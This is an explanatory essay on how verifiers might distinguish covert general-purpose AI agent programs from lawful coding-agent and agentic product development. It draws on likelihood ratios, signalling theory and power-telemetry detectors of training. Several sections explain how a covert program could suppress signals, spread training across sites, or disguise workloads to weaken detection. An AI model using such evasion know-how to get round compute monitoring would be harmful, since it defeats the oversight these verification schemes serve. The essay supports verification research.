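# Which signals distinguish a covert AI agent program from legitimate agentic product work

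## The two explanations and how evidence separates them

A covert AI agent program is an undeclared effort to build an autonomous general-purpose AI agent where the rules forbid such agents or require developers to declare them. An AI agent is, roughly, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking its own actions, such as running programs, browsing websites or sending messages. Agentic product work is the lawful, declared development of products that also act over many steps, such as coding assistants that repair software and computer-use tools that operate a screen and mouse as an office worker would. Both need AI chips, machine-learning engineers and much the same training data. When an outside observer sees an organization acquire all of these, there are two possible explanations, and most of the visible evidence fits both.

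### Rules that allow tools and restrict agents

The problem arises from proposals that would allow some kinds of AI and forbid others. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sorts systems by autonomy (how far a system acts without people), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how well it performs them). Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre would forbid systems that are high in all three and allow the rest as "Tool AI", on condition that people stay closely involved in what a system does or that its developer can guarantee limits on what it does alone. He expects the permitted systems to support an enormous industry,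 so a violator would have many lawful companies to hide among.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes limits on the same three properties as a safety technique for systems that perform critical functions. Other proposals would restrict AI based on its capability. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Fortune reported on the bill in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (September 23, 2026). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), condensed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), has a similar target. Neither the bill nor the treaty bans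 agents as such, but both would cover a sufficiently capable general agent.

Any rule of this kind needs a verifier, whether a treaty body, a national regulator or a rival government's intelligence service. Declared companies are easier to check because inspectors know where to go. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the main difficulty with undeclared projects is learning that they exist. Chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and early research needs few of them. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Proving an idea at scale takes far more hardware, so a serious program becomes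 easier to detect as it grows.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers can spread one training run over many small sites. Even when a verifier knows where a data center is, it is hard to establish what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Until then, verifiers depend heavily on signs they can observe from outside.

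### Where a tool ends and an agent begins

Outward signs are harder to read because tools and agents differ in degree, not in kind. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and draws out four common properties, all of which come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (the power to perceive and change an environment), goal complexity and generality. On the autonomy scale, a system at level A.0 does only what its user dictates. At A.3 it performs most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, at A.4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. Efficacy depends on the environment as well as the system, so an agent with intermediate influence rates E.2 inside a simulation, E.3 if people must carry out its suggestions, and E.4 if it can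 act on the physical world directly.

A coding assistant that takes a vague bug report, investigates, rewrites several files and gives the result to a programmer for approval would rate around A.3 or A.4. Without the approval step, the same model would rate higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different agentic profiles depending on its environment and its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory. An inspector with a complete copy of a model would still not know whether its owner was running it as a tool or as an agent.

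Other attempts to define agents also produce a spectrum. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets minimum requirements for an agent and then grades systems on five dimensions, including how coherently they behave over time. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that AI agents lack a standard definition and classes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as a general-purpose agent because it can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. So a product that programmers buy openly may already count as general-purpose. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which analyzed 177,000 software tools that agents can call, found that use is concentrating on general-purpose tools that let agents act in unconstrained settings such as the open internet.

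Tool use does not show which explanation is right either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system whose core only makes predictions and pursues no goals, while the surrounding software searches databases or performs other operations under audited rules. From outside, its traffic could look like an agent's. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), high capability without agency is possible in theory, but economic pressure to reduce human oversight will probably keep pushing developers toward autonomy. If so, lawful products will gradually approach whatever limit the rules set, and their traces will increasingly resemble those of products that exceed it.

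### How a coding assistant learns its work

The overlap is clearest in training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of training the model behind the coding tool Cursor.

The Cursor team started with Kimi K2.5, an existing general-purpose model with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and trained it further on a large amount of data, mostly code. This gave the model knowledge of software but little practice in doing a programmer's job. It got that practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts its parameters according to the results.

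Reinforcement learning needs environments. For a coding assistant, each one contains a copy of a software project, an instruction such as a bug report, and a way to grade the outcome. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses a very simple grader. When the model stops, the system runs the task's own tests and awards 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

The model then reads the instruction and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The environment returns the result, and the model chooses again. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and in *Rufus-Air* one rollout involves tens to hundreds of tool calls. Because the model runs untested commands, each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that it can break without consequence. Cursor also routes any internet traffic from its sandboxes through a filter.

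The model learns from comparisons between several rollouts of the same task. Suppose it tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training program makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these gaps. Developers also add other terms to the score. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives its reward as R = S − λC, where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at a given level of effort. Under this formula, a slow, expensive success earns less than a quick one.

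Long jobs involve more text than a model can handle at once. Cursor's model learns to summarize its progress and continue from the summary, and the final reward applies to the summaries as well as the work. This trains the model to stay on course over a long task, which the builder of an autonomous agent would also want.

A cheaper route uses tool-use data, which are step-by-step records of software use. For Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, a large model produced 258,000 recorded attempts at 51,000 tasks. Together AI kept the 155,000 best attempts that passed their tests and trained a much smaller model on them. Training one model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation.

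All of this takes computing on a scale that an analyst might once have taken as a sign of an agent laboratory, but neither a large footprint nor a small one rules out a coding product. Cursor's main training run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Its sandbox platform manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster and can start more than 500 a second, each able to run a browser and a graphical desktop. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition trained an earlier model on clusters across three continents, with updates passing through cloud storage. Cognition then tripled its number of environments for SWE-2. Cursor has said that a shortage of compute was holding back its training, and it turned to Colossus, xAI's data-center complex. By contrast, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports training a trillion-parameter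 model on coding tasks with only 64 H200 chips.

The resulting skill also extends beyond coding. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a code agent trained across about 120,000 environments, and reports that more of this training also improved the model on other types of task. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate specialists for software engineering, tool use, terminal work, web coding and general knowledge, then merging them into one model. It also describes varying the software around the model during training so that the model does not become dependent on a single interface. Such breadth is good engineering in a coding assistant, but it would be just as useful in a forbidden agent.

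### Four families of signals

The signals a verifier can observe from outside fall into four groups: chip rentals, hiring, procurement, and product signals. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could pick up the first two.

| Family | What it covers | Example of a signal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Goods, data and services an organization buys | A large order for graded training environments | A coding company is enlarging its task set, as Cognition did |
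| Hiring | Whom it recruits, and for what work | A run of vacancies for engineers who write tasks and graders | A product team needs more tasks for its next model |
| Compute | Chips it owns or rents, and what they do | Far more chip capacity than its customers' use requires | A company is training its next model, as Cursor did |
| Product | What it sells, releases and publishes | Heavy training with nothing on sale | A laboratory has not yet launched |

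Every example in the table could come from a covert program but also has an ordinary explanation. The strength of a signal as evidence depends on how much more often it would appear if the program existed than if it didn't.

### Suspicious and diagnostic

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. Write E for the observed signal:

likelihood ratio = P(E if there is a covert program) ÷ P(E if there is not)

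A ratio of one means the signal is equally probable either way and carries no information. The further the ratio lies from one, in either direction, the more diagnostic the signal is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when the probabilities are written as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

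Suppose that one in 200 organizations with substantial AI resources runs a covert program. (This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.) The odds that any one of them does are 1 to 199. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 199, a probability of about 1.5%. A signal with a ratio of 50 raises the odds to 50 to 199, or about 20%.

Suppose 10 of 2,000 organizations have covert programs and the other 1,990 are lawful. Large orders for training environments appear in 90% of the covert cases and 30% of the lawful ones, a ratio of 3. A verifier who investigates every such order will look at 9 covert programs and 597 lawful organizations. A rarer signal that appears in 50% of the covert cases and 1% of the lawful ones, a ratio of 50, would lead to 5 covert programs and about 20 lawful organizations. The rarer signal misses half the covert programs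 but is still a far better reason to send an inspector, even though four of every five visits would find nothing wrong.

A signal is suspicious if a covert program would probably produce it, but it is diagnostic only if lawful work probably would not. In the example, nearly every covert program orders environments, which makes the orders very suspicious, but they are weak evidence because lawful work often involves them too. Analysts who list what a covert agent program would need and then look for those things are estimating only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a covert program would produce the signal.

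Evidence can also lower the probability of a covert program. If a covert program is a fifth as likely as a lawful company to have paying customers for its agent, finding such customers gives a ratio of 0.2 and lowers the probability from one in 200 to about one in 1,000. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive for signals that raise the probability and negative for signals that lower it. The weights of independent signals can be added together. In base-10 logarithms, a ratio of 3 has a weight of about 0.5 and a ratio of 50 has a weight of about 1.7. A verifier who starts from one in 200 needs a total weight of about 2.3 to reach even odds.

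### Lawful compared with whom

The bottom half of the ratio depends on which lawful organizations the verifier has in mind. Three comparison groups matter here.

Some firms serve finished models to customers and train none of their own. Scher notes that under the draft treaty, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving existing models, so this group might then include some of the most capable organizations in the field. Agentic product companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, train models to act, then sell the resulting products. Secretive but lawful laboratories do research but publish little, perhaps to protect trade secrets or because a client insists on confidentiality, and they may sell nothing for years.

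A signal that separates covert programs from one kind of lawful organization may not separate them from another. Running rollouts in hundreds of thousands of sandboxes would be odd at a firm that only serves models, but coding companies do it routinely. Silence about one's work is normal in a secretive laboratory, though odd in a company that needs customers. When the verifier does not know which group a suspect would belong to if innocent, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the average rate across the groups, weighted by their share of the lawful population. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of covert programs run rollouts on a large scale, compared with 2% of serving firms, 90% of product companies and 60% of secretive laboratories. Compared with serving firms alone, the ratio is 45. If the lawful population is 60% serving firms, 30% product companies and 10% secretive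 laboratories, the average rate is about 34% and the ratio drops to 2.6.

The groups also overlap. Fireworks AI, which runs models for others, used clusters in the United States and Europe to generate the rollouts for Cursor's training. A verifier who classed Fireworks as purely a serving firm would have found training activity on its chips and raised a false alarm.

The numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a covert program shows a given signal, is harder to estimate because the published record contains no confirmed covert agent program. The covert projects in Scher's analysis are hypothetical, and the bans are still proposals, so there has been little for anyone to violate. Researchers therefore have to estimate the numerator from reasoning, experiments and cases in other fields. They can count how often lawful companies show the signal, and that frequency alone sets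 an upper limit on the ratio. Since no probability exceeds one, a signal that 30% of lawful companies show cannot have a likelihood ratio above about 3.3.

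## Theory: what gives an indicator discriminating power

A signal that fits both a covert program and legitimate product work does little to distinguish them, just as a fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness. The comparison comes from *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which grew out of articles for CIA analysts.

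In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good uses a die to show how small pieces of evidence add up. The die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. Each six has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of loading (1/3 ÷ 1/6), and every other throw has a ratio of 4/5 (2/3 ÷ 5/6). Good measures the weight of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A six adds about 3 decibans, and any other throw subtracts about 1. One deciban is roughly the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive.

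Turing noticed that if the die is fair, the ratios in favor of loading average exactly one (1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1). The same is true of any signal, so analysts can use this to check their guesses. Suppose an analyst assigns a signal a ratio of 50 and believes that 5% of lawful companies show it. Those companies alone would contribute 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 to an average that has to be 1, so at least one of the guesses is wrong.

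### From detecting training to detecting a program

Suppose a verifier has a test that detects AI training from outside a data center. It flags 99% of the facilities that are training and 3% of those that are not. (Researchers have measured rates of this kind on real chips.) The accuracy looks impressive, but it concerns training, and the verifier wants to know about a covert program. Write s for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and t for the probability that a facility of a given type is training when the verifier tests it. Then:

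P(flag) = s·t + f·(1 − t)

The first term covers facilities that the test flags while they are training, and the second covers facilities that it flags by mistake while they are doing something else. If a covert program is always training, t is 1 and the probability of a flag is 0.99. The probability for a lawful company depends on how often it trains.

| Lawful facilities that are training | P(flag) if lawful | Ratio of a flag | Ratio of a flag from a perfect test | Ratio of no flag |
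|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 33 | Infinite | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.126 | 7.9 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.894 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.094 |

The flag is strong evidence when the alternative is a firm that only serves finished models. When the alternative is a company that trains 90% of the time, the flag provides less than half a deciban of evidence, and even a perfect test would barely improve on that. The ratio cannot exceed s ÷ f, which depends on the test, or the covert value of t divided by the lawful value, which depends on the industry. When the second limit is lower, spending more on a better detector will barely raise the ratio.

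The last column looks more useful if a covert program trains all the time (t = 1), because a facility that does not set off the test is then probably not part of one. But if the program spreads its work so that each facility trains only half the time, the probability of a flag falls to 0.51. The ratio compared with the 90% companies is then 0.57, so a positive result from an accurate training detector becomes mild evidence of innocence.

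Courts face the same problem when a witness testifies that a defendant was at the scene of a crime. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, insist on separating the testimony from the event. Jurors first have to judge whether the defendant was there, given that the witness may be wrong, and then how strongly being there bears on guilt. If the witness saw only the defendant's car, jurors also have to judge whether the car's presence means the defendant was there.

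Extra stages between the activity and the test result weaken the evidence. Suppose the verifier's test detects a high, steady power draw, with the same 99% and 3% rates, and that 95% of training facilities and 20% of other facilities have such a draw. The test then flags about 94% of facilities that are training and 22% of those that are not. Against firms that never train, the ratio of these two rates drops from 33 to 4.2.

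A second detector does not necessarily help. *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) derives likelihood ratios for several unreliable sources or sensors reporting on the same event. Suppose two training detectors with the original error rates make their mistakes independently, and both flag a facility. Against firms that never train, the combined ratio is 33 × 33, or about 1,090. Against the companies of which 90% train, it rises only from 1.107 to 1.111. Likelihood ratios multiply only when the signals are independent given each explanation, and among these companies the two flags are not. The first flag makes it almost certain that the company is training, so the second adds almost nothing. Schum and Martin found that people tend to double-count this kind of redundant testimony.

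Dependence between signals is hard to avoid here because "lawful" covers several kinds of organization. Seeing one signal changes the odds among the three comparison groups, which changes how likely the next signal is. Good notes that weights of evidence can usually be added together only when each hypothesis fixes the probability of every observation. A verifier can avoid much of the error by comparing the suspect with each group separately.

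### How much, rather than whether

Almost any organization that trains agents needs training environments, so the bare fact that it buys some has a ratio close to one. The number it buys may be more informative. Let x be the natural logarithm of that number relative to a typical lawful developer. A typical developer then has x = 0, and one that buys 2.7 times as many has x = 1. Suppose x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centered on 0 for lawful developers and on 1 for covert programs. The likelihood ratio at any value of x is the height of the covert curve divided by the height of the lawful one:

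likelihood ratio = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) ÷ exp(−x²/2) = exp(x − 0.5)

The curves cross at x = 0.5, about 1.6 times the typical number, where the ratio is one. At x = 2.5, about 12 times the typical number, the ratio is about 7.4. At x = 0 it is 0.61, so buying an ordinary number is slight evidence of innocence. The question is therefore useful when the analyst measures the amount, although it had no value as a yes-or-no question.

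Much of this value disappears if the analyst turns the amount back into an alarm. An indicator's expected weight is the average weight of evidence it would provide if a covert program existed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, equal to about 4.3 decibans. The full measurement has an expected weight of 0.5 nats, while an alarm that reports only whether x is above 0.5 has about 0.31, and one set at 2.5 has only 0.10. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, proved that no statistical operation on a sample can increase the information in it, and that the information stays the same only if the operation yields a sufficient statistic, a summary that preserves everything relevant to the choice between the hypotheses. A yes-or-no alarm is usually not sufficient, so analysts should record the quantity even if they also set a threshold for action.

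The weight of evidence also varies widely around its average. In this example, 31% of covert programs would have x below 0.5 and so would produce evidence of innocence. Strong tests also have a wide spread. Good describes Turing's result that when weights in nats follow a normal distribution, their variance is twice their mean. A test with an average weight of 16 decibans (a ratio of 40) then has a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans (a ratio of 2.5). Good calls this spread disturbing and adds that the results can be worse when the weights are only approximately normal.

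The spread among lawful companies matters at least as much as their average. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, because a few very large developers buy enormous numbers of environments. The ratio at x = 2.5 drops from 7.4 to about 2. At x = 4, about 55 times the typical number, it is 0.58, so a purchase that large would count slightly against a covert program, because large lawful developers are more likely to buy on that scale. An analyst who knows only that covert programs would buy more on average cannot tell which standard deviation is correct. That depends on the largest lawful buyers, and there are few of them to count.

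### Rare signals, common signals and missing ones

Expected weight can also be used to compare a weak but frequent signal with a strong but rare one. *Kullback–Leibler information*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the general formula. For each possible outcome, the formula takes the logarithm of its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability under the first hypothesis. For a signal that is either present or absent, the average has only two terms.

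Suppose 90% of covert programs and 60% of lawful companies show a common signal, while 10% of covert programs and 0.2% of lawful companies show a rare one. If a covert program exists, the expected weights are:

common signal: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.23 nats

rare signal: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.002) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.998) = 0.391 − 0.093 = 0.30 nats

The rare signal provides more evidence on average, even though nine in ten covert programs never show it, but neither signal provides much alone. A verifier who starts from the earlier figure of one covert program in 200 organizations needs about 5.3 nats of evidence to reach even odds. If a covert program exists, the verifier would have to check about 18 independent signals of the rare kind, or about 23 of the common kind, to get that much evidence on average.

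The absence of the common signal is much stronger evidence against a covert program than the absence of the rare one. Only 10% of covert programs lack the common signal, compared with 40% of lawful companies, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the probability of a covert program from one in 200 to about one in 800. The absence of the rare signal has a ratio of 0.90 and lowers that probability only to about one in 222.

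The ranking reverses when the organization is innocent. The common signal then provides an average of 0.31 nats in favor of innocence, while the rare one provides 0.10. A verifier deciding where to send a few inspectors should look for rare, strong signals, but one trying to clear a long list of lawful companies will get further by checking for common signals that a covert program would almost certainly show. Good similarly argues that, for experiments in general, expected weight is, like money, an imperfect substitute for usefulness, and that the whole distribution of possible results matters.

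Analysts easily overlook missing evidence. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* notes that the preparations an enemy has not made for an attack may matter more than those it has. But a signal may be missing because nothing happened, because outsiders cannot normally observe it, because someone is hiding it or because nobody looked. Suppose the verifier has only a 50% chance of noticing the common signal when it is there. The verifier then sees it in 45% of covert cases and 30% of lawful ones, so seeing it still has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for not seeing it rises from 0.25 to 0.79 (0.55 ÷ 0.70), so patchy observation makes a missing signal much weaker evidence of lawful work.

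### What it costs to hide a signal

All these ratios are valid only if covert programs do nothing to change how they look, and a program that knows what verifiers are looking for has a reason to change. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* works through an invented set of evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements don't help answer the question, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are better evidence, since they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. A false statement is easy to make, but giving up contact with agents to hide a planned attack could spoil the operation.

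*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how differences in cost make a signal informative. An employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 1/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, so y* must be below 2. With a requirement of 1.5 units, education separates the two groups perfectly, even though in this example it makes no one more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

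A verifier can apply the same reasoning to evidence of innocence. A lawful company that opened its records to inspectors might lose some commercial secrecy, but a covert program that did so could be shut down. If the verifier offered freedom from further inspection in return for open records, many lawful companies would accept and a covert program would probably refuse. The test works less well against secretive laboratories, whose clients may demand so much confidentiality that opening the records would harm the laboratory nearly as much as it would harm a covert program. Such laboratories would also refuse, so refusal would not distinguish them from a covert program.

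Similar logic applies to incriminating signals. Suppose that 90% of covert programs and 10% of lawful companies would naturally show some signal, a ratio of 9. Suppose also that suppressing it would reduce a program's chance of discovery by 20 percentage points, and that discovery would destroy the program's value. Suppression is then worthwhile if it reduces that value by less than 20%. If the loss is 1%, programs will suppress the signal until it is no more common among them than among lawful companies, and the ratio will fall to one. If the loss is 50%, because the signal comes from something the program needs, programs won't suppress it and the ratio will stay at 9. If the loss varies between programs, and a quarter of those that would show the signal find it worth suppressing, the ratio will fall only to 6.75.

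Imitation also weakens reassuring signals. If covert programs can easily acquire or fake an ordinary feature of lawful companies, the feature's ratio rises toward one. If they cannot, its absence remains incriminating. The more common the feature is among lawful companies, the more incriminating its absence is. For example, if 90% of lawful companies have the feature and no covert program does, its absence has a ratio of 10.

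Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which a person cannot. Most evidence about an organization lies between the two. An organization can easily change how it describes its work, but it can do little to change how much electricity a given amount of computing requires, so electricity use is close to an index. It is still weak evidence of a covert program if a lawful company of the same size uses the same amount.

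The ratios can also change once verifiers rely on them. The more weight verifiers give a signal, the more a covert program gains by suppressing it, so a ratio estimated before any rule existed may be too high afterward. In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and revise their beliefs until they fit the results. Verifiers get much less of this feedback, since a program that hides successfully looks like a lawful company in their records. They can still judge how difficult or expensive hiding would be. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests noting beside each item of evidence how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake it, and how strong an incentive they would have to do so.

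## Experiments on compute: telling what the chips are doing

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), no published study as of April 2026 had measured how often power-based tests for AI training raise false alarms. By the end of October, three teams had published results for tests that detect training by its physical effects on the hardware. The tests do not read the model, its data or its code, so companies might accept them more readily than a full inspection.

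### How training shows in the power supply

A language model that is answering users runs only forward passes, which process text through the network layer by layer to produce a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the parameters. When a training run uses many chips, they usually stop at the end of each round to exchange results.

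Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that NVIDIA chips already report. They recorded nine signals every second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centers. These included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs (a finished model producing outputs) and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. From the readings they calculated 166 features, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. They used these features to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on 30-second stretches of runs that were not used to train it.

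The classifier detected 98.9% of the training and raised false alarms on 3.06% of everything else. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32, for the claim "this hardware is training", and the absence of an alarm has a ratio of about 0.011. Accuracy stayed above 99% on GPU models it had not been trained on. The version that Rahman and Tajdari designed for deployment distinguishes training from inference by the shape and rhythm of the readings, not their absolute levels. They also consider power draw a valuable clue that is hard to hide, because processing the same text takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference. An operator can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it without giving up the changes to the model.

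The built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training. The chip's power dips briefly during the update, probably because moving data in and out of memory limits how fast the update can run.

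Gargiulo and Kulp report overall accuracy rather than the ratio, but we can calculate a minimum for the ratio from their figures. Their data includes 510 recordings of training and 420 of other work, so 97% accuracy means about 30 errors. If all 30 were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be about 7% and the ratio about 14. Any other division of the errors would give a higher ratio.

A verifier is more likely to get one meter on a building's electricity supply than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether such a meter could pick up the rhythm of synchronous training. In this kind of training, all the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. In a real run, the rhythm changes speed as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the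 paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a tone as its frequency changes.

In a simulated data center, one main job, either training or inference, used 90% of the computing power while several smaller training jobs ran in the background. Using five minutes of meter readings, the method detected at least 96% of the main training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a ratio of at least 96. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

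This is the highest of the three ratios, but it has the weakest support. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from published work and wrote the model of inference themselves, without checking it against measurements. The 1% rate also comes from only two false alarms in 200 simulated traces, so the ratio could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

Disguising a training workload can lower detection in all of these tests, but it also tends to cost the operator compute.

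### Reinforcement learning spends most of its time on inference

Anyone building an agent would rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but none of the three datasets includes it with long rollouts. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs consist of supervised training and fine-tuning on machines with at most eight GPUs. They also had no examples of one model serving many users at once, as a serving site normally does. Gargiulo and Kulp's only training examples are fine-tuning runs, and their inference examples process text without generating any. Kimpson and colleagues simulated conventional synchronous training.

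The difference matters because generating a rollout is inference, and the model's parameters change only when a batch of rollouts goes to the trainer. In tests in *History Rhymes* (2025), generating rollouts took 84% of reinforcement learning time for a code model and 91% for a math model. In *ROSE* (2026), Gao, Zhao and colleagues found that it took over 70% when they trained models on two simple agent tasks.

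*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the larger reasoning model, generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in the stages of training specific to that model. The chips that generated rollouts drew an estimated 600 watts each, while those that updated the model drew between 130 and 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting. The paper describes rollout generation as functionally identical to large-scale inference.

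This reverses the pattern Rahman and Tajdari describe, in which training draws more power than inference. An update still takes more energy per word than inference, but the chips performing the updates are mostly idle. A verifier who looked for the chips with the highest power draw would find the ones doing inference.

The balance depends on the task and the equipment. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) limited theirs to about 4,000 or 8,000, and in several tests they assigned four times as many chips to training as to generation. They also describe different ways of dividing the work among chips. If the same chips alternate between generating and training, a detector might see bursts of training on all of them. If separate groups of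 chips do the two jobs, one group may look like a training cluster and the other like a serving site.

Olmo 3's trainer and generators also ran asynchronously, without waiting for each other at every step, which could blur the rhythm needed for detection with a facility meter. In a separate simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, three classifiers detected a training run with an irregular, asynchronous rhythm in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. All three also misclassified ordinary inference as training in every trace where requests arrived at a regular rhythm.

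### Serving an agent can look like training

Inference has two parts. In prefill, the model reads a prompt, processing many tokens at once. In decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, while decoding depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

Rahman and Tajdari compared the amount of arithmetic with memory traffic in 286 setups that involved no training. In 101 of them, the result fell within the range for training, and some prefill matched training almost exactly, so they needed to look at how the readings changed over time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings of prefill. One had learned only from ordinary workloads and labeled 2.4% of the prefill as training. The other had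 also learned from disguised training and labeled all of it as training. Kimpson used different measuring equipment, which may explain some of the errors, but a verifier could face the same problem when moving a classifier to a new site.

Agents do a lot of prefill because they must read the result of each action before they can continue. In the rollouts that Gao and colleagues studied, prefill accounted for 77% of the tokens with a smaller model and 86% with a larger one. *RollArt* (2025) reports the same pattern for tasks with many steps, while tasks with few steps and long reasoning involve mostly decoding. A customer's session with a coding assistant also has many steps, so a company that serves coding agents may set off a training detector more often than one that serves a simple chatbot, even if neither trains anything.

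Training and serving still differ in power use and network traffic. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) found that power drops sharply at regular intervals during fine-tuning, when the system pauses to save a copy of the model. Continuous serving has smaller power swings as it alternates between prefill and decoding. Reinforcement learning also produces network traffic that serving a finished model does not, because the trainer must keep sending updated parameters to the chips that generate rollouts. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) distinguishes this traffic from the exchanges between the training chips.

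Engineers are already reducing this traffic to save time. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes sending only the parameters that have changed, which makes each update 32 to 54 times smaller, or about 100 times with compression. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundredfold reduction leaves about 0.6 gigabytes to send. With less to send, the generating chips no longer need to be near the trainer. *TensorHub* (2026) reports an experiment that ran rollouts in a second data center, on chips intended for inference.

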